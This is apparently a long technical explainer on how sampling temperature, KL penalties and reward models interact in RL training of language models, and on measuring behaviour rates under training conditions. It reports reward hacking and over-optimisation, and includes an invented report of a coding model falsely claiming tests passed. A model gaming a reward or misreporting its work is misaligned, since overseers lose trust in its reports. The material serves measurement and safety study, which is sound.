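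A model might also withhold a behaviour from its samples, and then even a base rate measured under the exact training conditions would be too low. For the other cases, developers can repeat the measurement on checkpoints during the run, under the sampling conditions in use at that point, and include prompts that the training doesn't cover.

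## What do the KL penalty and the reward model assume about sampling?

The KL penalty and the reward model both act on outputs sampled during training. If users then sample the model at a lower temperature, its distance from the reference model can exceed the value logged during training. The reward model learned from outputs drawn under particular settings and may misjudge outputs drawn under others. Researchers have found signs of this, but few have tested the effect of temperature directly.

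### The ideal policy

For a single prompt, RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π that maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the weight of the penalty, and the sums cover every possible answer. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers during generation, solves this in four steps:

1. Add a term with a multiplier λ, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.
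2. Set the derivative for each answer to zero: r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Solve for π(y). The result is π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β), times a factor that is the same for every answer.
4. Choose that factor so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The ideal policy is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y) / β) over all answers. The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. Between two answers with the same reward, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's odds. Each extra β of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e, or about 2.7.

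Lambert shows that the objective equals a constant minus β × D_KL(π ‖ π*), so any departure from the ideal policy π* lowers it, including one caused by a change of temperature. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to human feedback and to verifiable rewards, but notes that PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective. The formula gives the policy that training moves toward, but a real run may stop well short of it.

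### Cooling the model after training

Cooling whole outputs to temperature T, as in the power distribution described earlier, turns the ideal policy into

π*_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) × exp(r(y) / (βT))

The reward now counts as if the penalty weight were βT instead of β, so a lower temperature acts like stronger optimisation.

Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, with equal probability under the reference model and rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1. The ideal policy gives the better answer a probability of 0.73 when sampled at T = 1 and 0.88 when sampled at T = 0.5. Its divergence from the untempered reference model rises from about 0.11 to 0.33 nats. Training with β = 0.5 and sampling at T = 1 would give the same 0.88. Lowering the temperature raises the expected reward, but the objective that training maximised falls from 0.62 to 0.55 because the KL penalty rises by more than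 the reward.

If training used a temperature other than 1 and divided the logits by it throughout, the power is the training temperature divided by the deployment temperature. NVIDIA's temperatures of 1.2 in training and 0.6 in evaluation would give a power of 2, as in the example. For longer outputs, lowering the temperature at each token only approximates the formula, as explained earlier.

The reference term is also raised to the power 1/T, so lowering the temperature strengthens the reference model's preferences along with the reward. The next table uses the same example, except that the reference model gives the better answer a probability of only 20%.

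| Model | Probability of the better answer | Divergence from the untempered reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, T = 1 | 20% | 0 |
| Trained with β = 1, T = 1 | 40% | 0.11 |
| Trained with β = 1, T = 0.5 | 32% | 0.04 |
| Trained with β = 0.5, T = 1 | 65% | 0.47 |

Here lowering the temperature undoes part of what training achieved, because the worse answer is still more probable after training. Halving β makes the better answer more probable. A lower temperature therefore resembles stronger optimisation only where the reward has outweighed the reference model's preference for the worse answer, or where the reference model had no such preference.

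Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to change β after training without this side effect. Their method runs both models and combines their logits for each token:

λ × (trained model's logits) + (1 − λ) × (reference model's logits)

The user chooses this λ, which is unrelated to the multiplier above. The method approximates a model trained with a penalty weight of β/λ. With λ = 2, it doubles the trained model's logits and subtracts the reference model's. Cooling to T = 0.5 also doubles the trained model's logits but subtracts nothing, so it amplifies the reference model's contribution to them too.

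The token-by-token version is again an approximation, but Liu and colleagues report that it behaves much like a model retrained with the new β. As an example, they asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0 and advised against making one at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still objected, but the text began to lose coherence and words ran together.

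### What the logged KL figure leaves out

A model that training has not changed has a logged KL divergence of zero. Suppose it is deployed with greedy decoding, and its top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 1,000 positions. The reference model at temperature 1 assigns the resulting answer a probability of 0.9^1000, so the deployed policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 105 nats, all due to the change in temperature. A low KL divergence in the training log therefore does not limit how far the deployed policy can be from the reference.

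*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that the per-token KL penalties add up to the KL divergence for the whole output if later tokens are not discounted. But this sum depends on which texts the policy samples, and lowering the sampling temperature also changes which texts those are.

A program can calculate "the KL" in several ways when sampling at a temperature other than 1. The table shows four of them for both versions of the example.

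| What the program cools to T = 0.5 | Reference gives the better answer 50% | Reference gives the better answer 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Only the sampling | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| The sampling and the trained model's log-probabilities | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| The sampling and both models' log-probabilities | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The second row is a mistake that is easy to make. Lambert's example code takes log-probabilities straight from the logits, which is right at T = 1, but at any other sampling temperature the average no longer measures a divergence between two distributions. In the right-hand column, it would even be negative at T = 0.4. (The informal test of logit scaling described earlier left out the same division.)

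The last two rows are both valid but make different comparisons. The third compares the cooled model with the reference at T = 1. The fourth compares the models before and after training, both sampled at T = 0.5. With the 20% reference, the better answer goes from 6% to 32% in the fourth row, a larger change than the third row shows.

The reference model may also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the developers replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. If the reference were replaced this way in the first version of the example, and each phase reached its ideal policy, the probability of the better answer would rise from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. At the end of the second phase, the logged KL from the new reference would be 0.07 nats, while the KL from the original model would be 0.33 nats.

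Rare behaviour can change a lot even when the KL divergence is small and correctly measured. If training raises the rate of a false claim from 0.01% to 1% of answers and changes nothing else, the divergence is only about 0.04 nats per answer.

Divergence can still be informative. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, closely tracked how much the model forgot about older tasks (R² = 0.96). Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over the starting model's outputs, while the usual penalty averages over the trained model's, so a developer who wants this measure has to compute it separately.

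### What the reward model learned from

A reward model learns from comparisons between particular answers, so its scores on unfamiliar kinds of answer depend on how the network generalises.

OpenAI's summarisation data show how narrow the range of recorded sampling settings for training answers can be. Hugging Face's later reproduction of the project lists the names of the models and settings that produced each pair of summaries. The only temperature named in the training data is 0.7, though many names don't include one. The validation data also include samples at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, and samples with top-p between 0.7 and 0.95. They contain 241 combinations of sources, compared with 47 in the training data.

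Reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters agreed with the labellers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of validation pairs. Hugging Face says accuracy was lower on these pairs than in training because many validation summaries came from unfamiliar sources. The validation data include about 410 comparisons between summaries by one model at T = 0.3, 0.5 and 1, which would allow a rough test of temperature. However, the study reports accuracy by labelling batch and labeller confidence, not by temperature, so the effect of temperature remains unknown.

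The length limit and the stop rule also matter, because these reward models were trained to give a score only at the end-of-text token. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a summary ending in "leave me alone?" scores 0.65 at that token, but the model's output just after "alone" is −1.83. A length limit that cut the summary there could turn a good score into a bad one, even though the text is almost the same.

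*DeepSeek-R1* describes a similar gap in length. Its developers trained their reward models on texts of up to 8,192 tokens but set no explicit limit when using them. The helpfulness model received only the final summary of each answer, which kept its input short. The safety model received the whole response, including the reasoning. The first RL stage allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. If the second stage kept that limit, the safety model could have scored texts up to four times as long as any in its training data.

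### Over-optimisation

Even when the sampling settings stay the same, RL moves the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are wrong. Lambert defines over-optimisation as when pursuing a substitute goal first improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it.

In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, higher KL divergence brought higher rewards but less natural text, according to Liu and colleagues. In the 2020 summarisation project, human judges preferred summaries from more strongly optimised models up to a point, after which quality fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Anthropic researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset and used one for RL. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that model no longer meant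 higher scores from the other, as Lambert recounts.

The KL penalty doesn't always prevent over-optimisation. Hugging Face sampled at T = 0.7 with β = 0.05, and two runs of its 1-billion-parameter model reached divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At 85 nats, the penalty subtracts 4.25 points from the reward, yet both runs had higher total rewards than the others. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred their summaries to human ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter model. The over-optimised summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The small reward model was already weak, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs.

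DeepSeek saw the same problem in a much larger model. When its researchers trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, fell. They therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the second RL stage, and they warn that more such steps may lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. The evidence is a single pair of curves and doesn't compare temperatures, so it shows over-optimisation but not whether the sampling settings contributed.

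In principle, lowering the temperature after training could push a model past the peak. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) measured several trained models at four deployment temperatures with a "gold" reward, a score that stands in for true quality. All did best at T = 0.7 and considerably worse at 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Over-optimisation could explain the drop below 0.7, but so could repetition and other problems of sampling at low temperatures. One training method's advantage was also less clear at lower temperatures.

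### Does a higher temperature confuse reward models?

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B answered maths problems several times, and a reward model picked the best answer. The accuracy of the picked answers fell steadily as the sampling temperature rose, while majority-vote accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct answer stayed stable until about T = 0.9. Even at ordinary settings, using a reward model could be worse than majority voting. On MATH500, Llama scored 57% with majority voting, 47% with one reward model and 62% with another.

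Li and colleagues attribute this to rare wrong answers. For most problems, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples, and higher temperatures produced more such answers. They suspect that these answers fall outside the reward model's training data. To address this, they add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer, so that a single overrated solution counts for less.

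A simpler explanation for part of the result is that a higher temperature usually produces more wrong answers, which give the reward model more chances to make a mistake even if it scores high-temperature samples as reliably as low-temperature ones. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the reward model's accuracy on equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each temperature.

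The experiment also only chooses among finished answers and doesn't train on them. The same mistakes could hurt RL, because an overrated answer gets a large advantage and becomes more common. But RL averages over all the rollouts in a batch, so a single overrated answer matters less than when the program keeps only the top-scoring answer.

*InCo-DPO* (2025), a study of training on preference pairs, found that sampling temperature hardly affected the average reward, although the gap between the better and worse answers in a pair grew with temperature. This suggests that temperature may matter little within a moderate range. However, a stable average doesn't show that the scores are right, since it could also result from a reward model overrating incoherent answers.

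*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured reward models' accuracy and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) after changing the language of prompts and answers or altering them artificially. Taking the same measurements on answers sampled at different temperatures would fill much of the gap.

### Rewards that a program computes

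One objection is that automatically checked rewards avoid this problem. The checking program has no training data that sampled text could differ from, and it gives the same text the same score at any temperature. DeepSeek's developers chose such rewards for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with learned reward models in large-scale RL.

The objection is right about the learned model's errors, but a program can also reward something other than what the developer wants. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of a model's reasoning written in the target language. This reward kept the reasoning in one language and made it easier to read, but slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark.

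Expected reward also still depends on the sampler:

J_T = Σ_y π_T(y) r(y)

Even with a correct checker, temperature can change the average reward, because it changes π_T(y) while r(y) stays the same. The rewards of 1 and 0 in the earlier example could have come from a perfect checker, and with the 20% reference the average reward would still fall from 0.40 at T = 1 to 0.32 at T = 0.5.

This dependence would almost disappear if RL reached the ideal policy with a very small penalty. DeepSeek used β = 0.001 in the first stage. At that value, the ideal policy would multiply the probability of a correct answer worth one point, relative to a wrong one, by exp(1000), and practically every sample would be correct at any ordinary temperature. Real training stops far short of the ideal policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, so it was still wrong on more than a fifth of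 attempts.

DeepSeek's standard evaluation used T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 rather than greedy decoding, which caused more repetition and made scores vary more between checkpoints. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rollouts used T = 1. Average training reward and evaluation accuracy could therefore differ even with the same problems and a perfect checker.

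## How is behaviour under training conditions measured?

The most direct method is to run the training system's own sampler on the training prompts before the first update and grade the outputs. Sampling the same prompts under the evaluation and deployment settings then shows how much each difference in settings affects behaviour. The statistics are harder than they look because outputs from the same prompt resemble each other and some behaviours are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

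The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the sampling conditions of the rollout system as it runs.
2. Draw several outputs for each of a few hundred training prompts through that system, and again under the evaluation and deployment settings.
3. Grade every output with one grader, after checking the grader against human labels.
4. Compare the settings prompt by prompt.
5. Repeat the measurement on checkpoints during training.

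### Recording the sampler

Larsen's refusal study is a useful example for this record. It lists the vLLM, PyTorch and CUDA versions, the GPU, the batch size, the sampling settings and seeds, the length limit, the chat template, the system prompt setting, and the judges with their temperatures. For an RL run, the record also needs the checkpoint, the stop rule, the numerical precision and any tools, and should state whether the engine returns raw or processed log-probabilities.

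The evaluator should take the sampling values from the request the engine receives, because software between the configuration file and the engine can fill in defaults or change the prompt template. To check the template, the evaluator can save a few complete training prompts as token IDs and compare them with the evaluation prompts. This will reveal differences such as a missing system message or an extra line break.

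Small changes of wording can greatly change how often a rare behaviour occurs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most effective of its 25 paraphrases. Typical differences are smaller, but this result is a good reason to sample the exact training prompts rather than similar ones.

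### Drawing the outputs

The evaluator picks prompts at random from the training set. Drawing as many outputs per prompt as training will put in a group lets the evaluator directly measure the share of groups that contain both successes and failures.

Changing one setting at a time shows which one causes a difference in behaviour. Suppose training uses T = 1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and evaluation uses T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and a limit of 32,000. The evaluator samples under the training settings, then with each of the three settings changed on its own, and finally with all three changed. The separate effects may not add up to the total, because top-p removes more tokens at a low temperature. Cutting a 32,000-token output after 8,000 tokens gives exactly what the shorter limit would have given. The outputs from the run where only the limit changed can therefore also supply the results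 for the training settings, without a separate run.

Drawing more samples reduces the random error within each setting but not the differences between settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats temperature and scoring method as fixed effects for this reason, and recommends reporting results under the alternative settings alongside the main estimate.

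*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in the results, unless the lower temperature is the object of study. In one example, a model answers true-or-false questions at T = 1, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so its average accuracy is 2/3. Under greedy decoding, the model is right on every question where that probability exceeds 1/2, which raises its accuracy to 3/4. Each answer is now repeatable, but the score no longer matches accuracy at T = 1, and expected scores vary more across questions.

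For each output, the evaluator records whether the behaviour occurred, the reward, whether the length limit cut the text off, and whether the text is coherent. Estimating entropy takes no extra work if the engine returns processed log-probabilities, because the average of −log π over the sampled tokens is an unbiased estimate of the sampler's average entropy per token.

### How many prompts and how many outputs

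If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an evaluator who finds no cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. With 500 outputs, the bound is 0.6%. At that rate, a batch of 8,192 rollouts would contain about 49 cases.

The bound requires independent outputs, and several outputs from one prompt are not independent. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar they are. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if a prompt always gives the same result. With m outputs per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent outputs by the design effect:

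1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 300 prompts, 10 outputs per prompt, a rate of 5% and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 3,000 outputs give about as much precision as 811 independent ones. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 811), or about 1.5 percentage points. Ignoring the correlation would give about 0.8 points.

| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs | Margin at a 5% rate |
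|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.8 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 811 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 309 | 2.4 points |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 977 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,703 | 0.8 points |

Adding prompts makes an estimate more precise far more effectively than sampling more outputs per prompt. If outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, any number of them gives no more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent outputs.

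Published correlations between answers to the same prompt vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, asked four models each of 120 prompts five times and found a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At 0.95, a second answer to the same prompt adds almost nothing to the estimate of the average. An evaluator should therefore estimate ρ from a pilot sample of the behaviour in question, taken at the training temperature.

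The correlation also weakens the bound when the sample contains no cases. If none of 3,000 outputs from 300 prompts shows the behaviour, the simple formula gives a bound of 0.1%. But if each prompt either always or never produces the behaviour, the sample contains only 300 independent results, and the bound is 1%.

These margins apply when the prompts are a sample from a larger set. If the 300 prompts are all the prompts in the training run, sampling error comes only from the randomness of the outputs, and the margin in the example falls to about 0.7 points.

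### Intervals for small counts

The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. It works badly for rare behaviour. With two cases in 100 independent outputs, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, and with no cases it has no width at all. The Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, gives 0.6% to 7.0% for two cases and 0% to 3.7% for none. (The upper limit for none is higher than the 3% from the 3/n rule because this is a two-sided interval.)

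Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of evaluations with known true rates in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did better, as did Bayesian intervals, which start by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then update on the data.

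For outputs grouped by prompt, a common solution is to bootstrap by prompt:

1. Draw 300 prompts at random from the 300, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the outputs of each prompt drawn, and compute the rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Bootstrapping by individual output rather than by prompt would ignore the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Bootstrapping by prompt fails if the sample contains no cases of the behaviour, since every resample then also has none, and it is unreliable if all the cases come from a handful of prompts. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions and prefers standard errors that account for groups of related questions. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, his adjusted standard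 error was three times the unadjusted one.

Bowyer and colleagues found that neither of these approaches was reliable for small tests. In their simulation of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size. The data were simulated from the same kind of model, which favours the Bayesian method, but it generally still performed well when they changed the assumed spread of rates. For a common behaviour on several hundred prompts, the methods should give nearly the same results. If only five or ten prompts produce the behaviour, the Bayesian model is the safer choice.

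To compare two settings, the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other for each prompt and averages the differences. Some prompts produce more of the behaviour under both settings, and subtraction cancels that shared variation. If the two settings' rates vary equally across prompts and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the part of the variance that comes from differences between prompts. The bootstrap also keeps this benefit if each resample uses the same prompts for both settings. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes grouped and paired intervals from ordinary evaluation logs.

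### Errors in the grader

If the grader catches a share s of true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the other outputs, the observed rate is

observed = s × p + f × (1 − p)

which rearranges to p = (observed − f) / (s − f). With s = 90% and f = 1%, an observed rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 4.5%, a small correction. But a true rate of 0.1% produces an observed rate of 1.1%, nearly all of it false alarms. For rare behaviour, a person should therefore read every flagged output.

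False alarms matter even more when an evaluator asks whether a prompt ever produces the behaviour. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers at T = 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them, compared with 1.6% under greedy decoding. If every answer were safe, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The judge used in the study found a harmful answer to only 17.9% of requests from Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate on that model was at most about 1 in 50,000, but the rate could be higher on another model's text.

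Asking the grader again doesn't remove its errors, because a model that misreads a text once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times, and the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Changing the grader can also shift the whole result. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1%. One labelled 5.6% of the answers as full compliance and the other 8.3%, a rate almost 50% higher. An evaluator who used one judge for the training settings and the other for deployment could therefore measure a difference that size when behaviour had not changed. Even a single grader may make more mistakes on the unusual text produced at high temperatures, so the human-labelled sample should include outputs from every setting.

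### Reusing outputs at another temperature

An evaluator can use stored outputs sampled at T = 1 to estimate how often a behaviour occurs at another temperature, without generating new outputs. The evaluator weights each output by its importance ratio, which is its probability at the new temperature divided by its probability at T = 1, and then calculates the weighted share of outputs that show the behaviour.

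This calculation needs the full set of logits at every position. The softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, and a log-probability recorded at T = 1 isn't enough to calculate that sum at T = 0.7. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, storing all the logits for a 1,000-token answer takes about 300 megabytes. To use less storage, one can save only the sampled token's logit and one sum per temperature of interest, or run the finished text through the model again.

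The weights quickly become very uneven. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

It equals the number of outputs if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if one output dominates. Take the earlier distribution of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at every position, which becomes about (0.690, 0.256, 0.053) at T = 0.7. The average squared weight for one token is

0.690² / 0.6 + 0.256² / 0.3 + 0.053² / 0.1 ≈ 1.042

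For 100 tokens this factor becomes 1.042¹⁰⁰, or about 59, so the effective sample size is 1/59 of the actual one, or 1.7%. For 8,192 outputs, the effective sample size is about 139.

| Output length | From T = 1 to 0.95 | From T = 1 to 0.9 | From T = 1 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 99% | 96% | 66% |
| 100 tokens | 92% | 70% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 43% | 3% | practically 0% |

In real text, near-certain tokens slow the collapse. The calculation also needs to cover only the tokens that determine the behaviour. If the first ten tokens determine whether the model refuses, the evaluator can weight each output by those ten alone and keep 66% of the sample at T = 0.7.

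A high effective sample size can mislead because it is calculated only from the outputs in the sample. If a type of answer is common at the new temperature but missing from the stored outputs, the importance weights will not show the gap. Reweighting is therefore best for small temperature changes and short outputs. For a change from 1 to 0.7 on long answers, sampling again takes less compute than collecting enough old outputs.

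### What the training logs report

Before comparing behaviour, a developer should check the trainer's probabilities against the sampler's. The libraries verl and ms-swift log this comparison in nearly the same form. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025) documents verl's version and includes example code that issues warnings. In the table, r is the trainer's probability for a sampled token divided by the sampler's. The third column gives the values expected if the sampler uses T = 0.7 but the trainer does not divide the logits by T, again with the distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

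| Diagnostic | Calculation over sampled tokens | Forgotten temperature | Warning in Li's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | average of −log r | 0.023 | above 0.1 in size |
| K3, a steadier estimate of the same KL | average of r − log r − 1 | 0.023 | none |
| Mean ratio | average of r | 1.00 | below 0.5 or above 2 |
| Spread of the ratio | standard deviation of r | 0.24 | above 1 |
| Chi-squared divergence | average of r², minus 1 | 0.06 | above 1 |
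| Effective sample size, as a share | 1 / average of r², after scaling r to average 1 | 0.94 | below 0.3 |

None of the warnings would go off, even though the sampler is running at the wrong temperature. The thresholds are set to detect mismatch large enough to destabilise training, but an evaluator needs to know whether the distributions are the same. A better reference is the value from a run known to be correct.

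The mean ratio is more useful as a test for truncation. If the sampler can produce every token that the trainer gives nonzero probability, r averages exactly 1 over the sampler's draws. If a top-p cut removes 10% of the probability and the trainer doesn't apply the same cut, the average is 0.9.

Both libraries also log perplexity, the exponential of the average −log probability per token. A model that always chooses evenly among five tokens has a perplexity of 5. The difference between the trainer's log-perplexity and the sampler's shows which one assigns lower probability to the sampled text. verl computes `log_ppl_diff` as the sampler's value minus the trainer's, so a positive result means that the trainer assigns higher probability. In swift, a positive value means that the trainer assigns lower probability, according to its *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documentation.

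verl and swift differ more in how they compute `chi2_seq`. verl uses the product of the token ratios over the whole answer, while swift uses their geometric mean. For 100-token answers in the forgotten-temperature example, the expected value is about 336 by verl's formula and −0.04 by swift's. The value verl logs would usually be much lower than 336, because the expected value depends on a few answers with very large ratios, which most batches don't contain.

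Either library can log these figures without changing the training loss. In verl, the developer turns on `calculate_log_probs` and leaves the corrections off; in swift, the developer turns on `log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics`. The figures are easiest to interpret on the first batch, before any update, because later ones can mix numerical differences with the effect of older weights. This is particularly true in verl's "bypass" mode, where the comparison uses the policy that training is updating.

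### Behaviour too rare to sample

Direct sampling is impractical for a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10 million outputs, but an evaluator can still compute the probability of a particular output that shows it. The evaluator writes the output, runs it through the model once after the training prompt, and multiplies the token probabilities under the training temperature and truncation. The product is a lower bound on the behaviour's rate, because the model could express the same behaviour in many other ways. For a long or unusual text, the bound may be far too low to be useful.

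Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict what will happen on many more prompts than they test. Their method looks at how the highest probabilities are distributed across prompts:

1. Compute p, the probability of the behaviour, for each prompt in a sample.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
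4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as the top prompt in 100,000.

Along the line, −log₁₀ p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 in 100 prompts reach a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 reach 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast probabilities are about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

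Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the model's highest probability of producing a fixed harmful text across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A developer can use such a forecast to judge whether a behaviour is likely to appear within a thousand rollouts or only within a billion, but it is too imprecise to distinguish ten expected cases from a hundred.

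The method assumes that the tested prompts and the later ones come from the same source. This is a serious limitation in deployment, where users change what they ask, but much less so before RL, because the evaluator can choose test prompts at random from the training set. The forecast still covers only the starting model, and training will change the probabilities from the first update. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes the approach as suited to anticipating when rare failures might emerge at scale, rather than measuring the probability of one event.

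Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model answers a single prompt harmfully, however the answer is worded. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its importance ratio. Long answers would normally make these weights collapse, as they do when the temperature is changed. To counter this, the researchers also mix some of the original model into the sampler, and may switch entirely to the original after the first few tokens, which gives every later token a ratio of 1. An automatic search chooses the strength of the alteration, the mix and when to switch.

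In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They checked the results against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which are imprecise at low rates. Ten cases in 10,000 samples are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single-turn prompts and on models that don't reason before answering.

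*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer alternative that uses the original model alone. The method generates many answers in parallel and periodically shifts the sampling budget towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. Because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, it should be easier to combine with a training system's own sampler than an altered model would be.

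### An invented example of a report

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to train a coding model with RL and wants to know how often it claims tests passed when it never ran them. The evaluator picks 300 training prompts at random and draws 10 outputs per prompt under each of three settings.

| | Training | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and truncation | T = 1, none | T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 | T = 0.8, none |
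| Length limit | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| System prompt | training | training | product |
| False claims in 3,000 outputs | 150 | 24 | 60 |
| Rate, with 95% interval | 5.0% (3.7% to 6.7%) | 0.8% (0.3% to 2.3%) | 2.0% (1.2% to 3.2%) |
| Prompts with at least one false claim | 59 | 4 | 25 |
| Prompts with both passing and failing outputs | 64% | 38% | 49% |
| Outputs that reach the length limit | 11% | 1% | 1% |
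| Incoherent outputs | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Entropy per token (nats) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, calculated from the equivalent number of independent outputs. That number is 811 for training and deployment, where ρ is 0.3, and 391 for evaluation, where four prompts produced all 24 cases and ρ is 0.74.

Based on the training column, the developer should expect about 410 false claims in the first training batch of 8,192 rollouts, compared with only 66 based on the evaluation column. The two rates differ by 4.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.3 points with pairing and 1.7 without it.

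Of the factors changed one at a time, temperature has the largest effect. Lowering it to 0.6 reduces the rate from 5.0% to 1.4%, while adding the top-p cut reduces it to 4.1% and using the longer limit gives 5.2%. The product's system prompt accounts for part of the deployment result, since the training prompt at T = 0.8 gives 3.1%.

The evaluator also compares rewards under the training settings. The average reward is 0.71 for outputs with a false claim and 0.46 for the others. The gap is similar on the 59 prompts that produced at least one output with a false claim, so RL will probably make the behaviour more common unless the developer changes the reward.

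Two people read every output that the grader flagged and removed the false alarms from the count. They also read 300 unflagged outputs from each setting and found no missed cases. That sample is too small to rule out a miss rate of 1%, which would add almost one percentage point to each figure. That increase would make little difference to the training result but could more than double the evaluation result. The developer would need to check several thousand unflagged outputs to settle the evaluation result.

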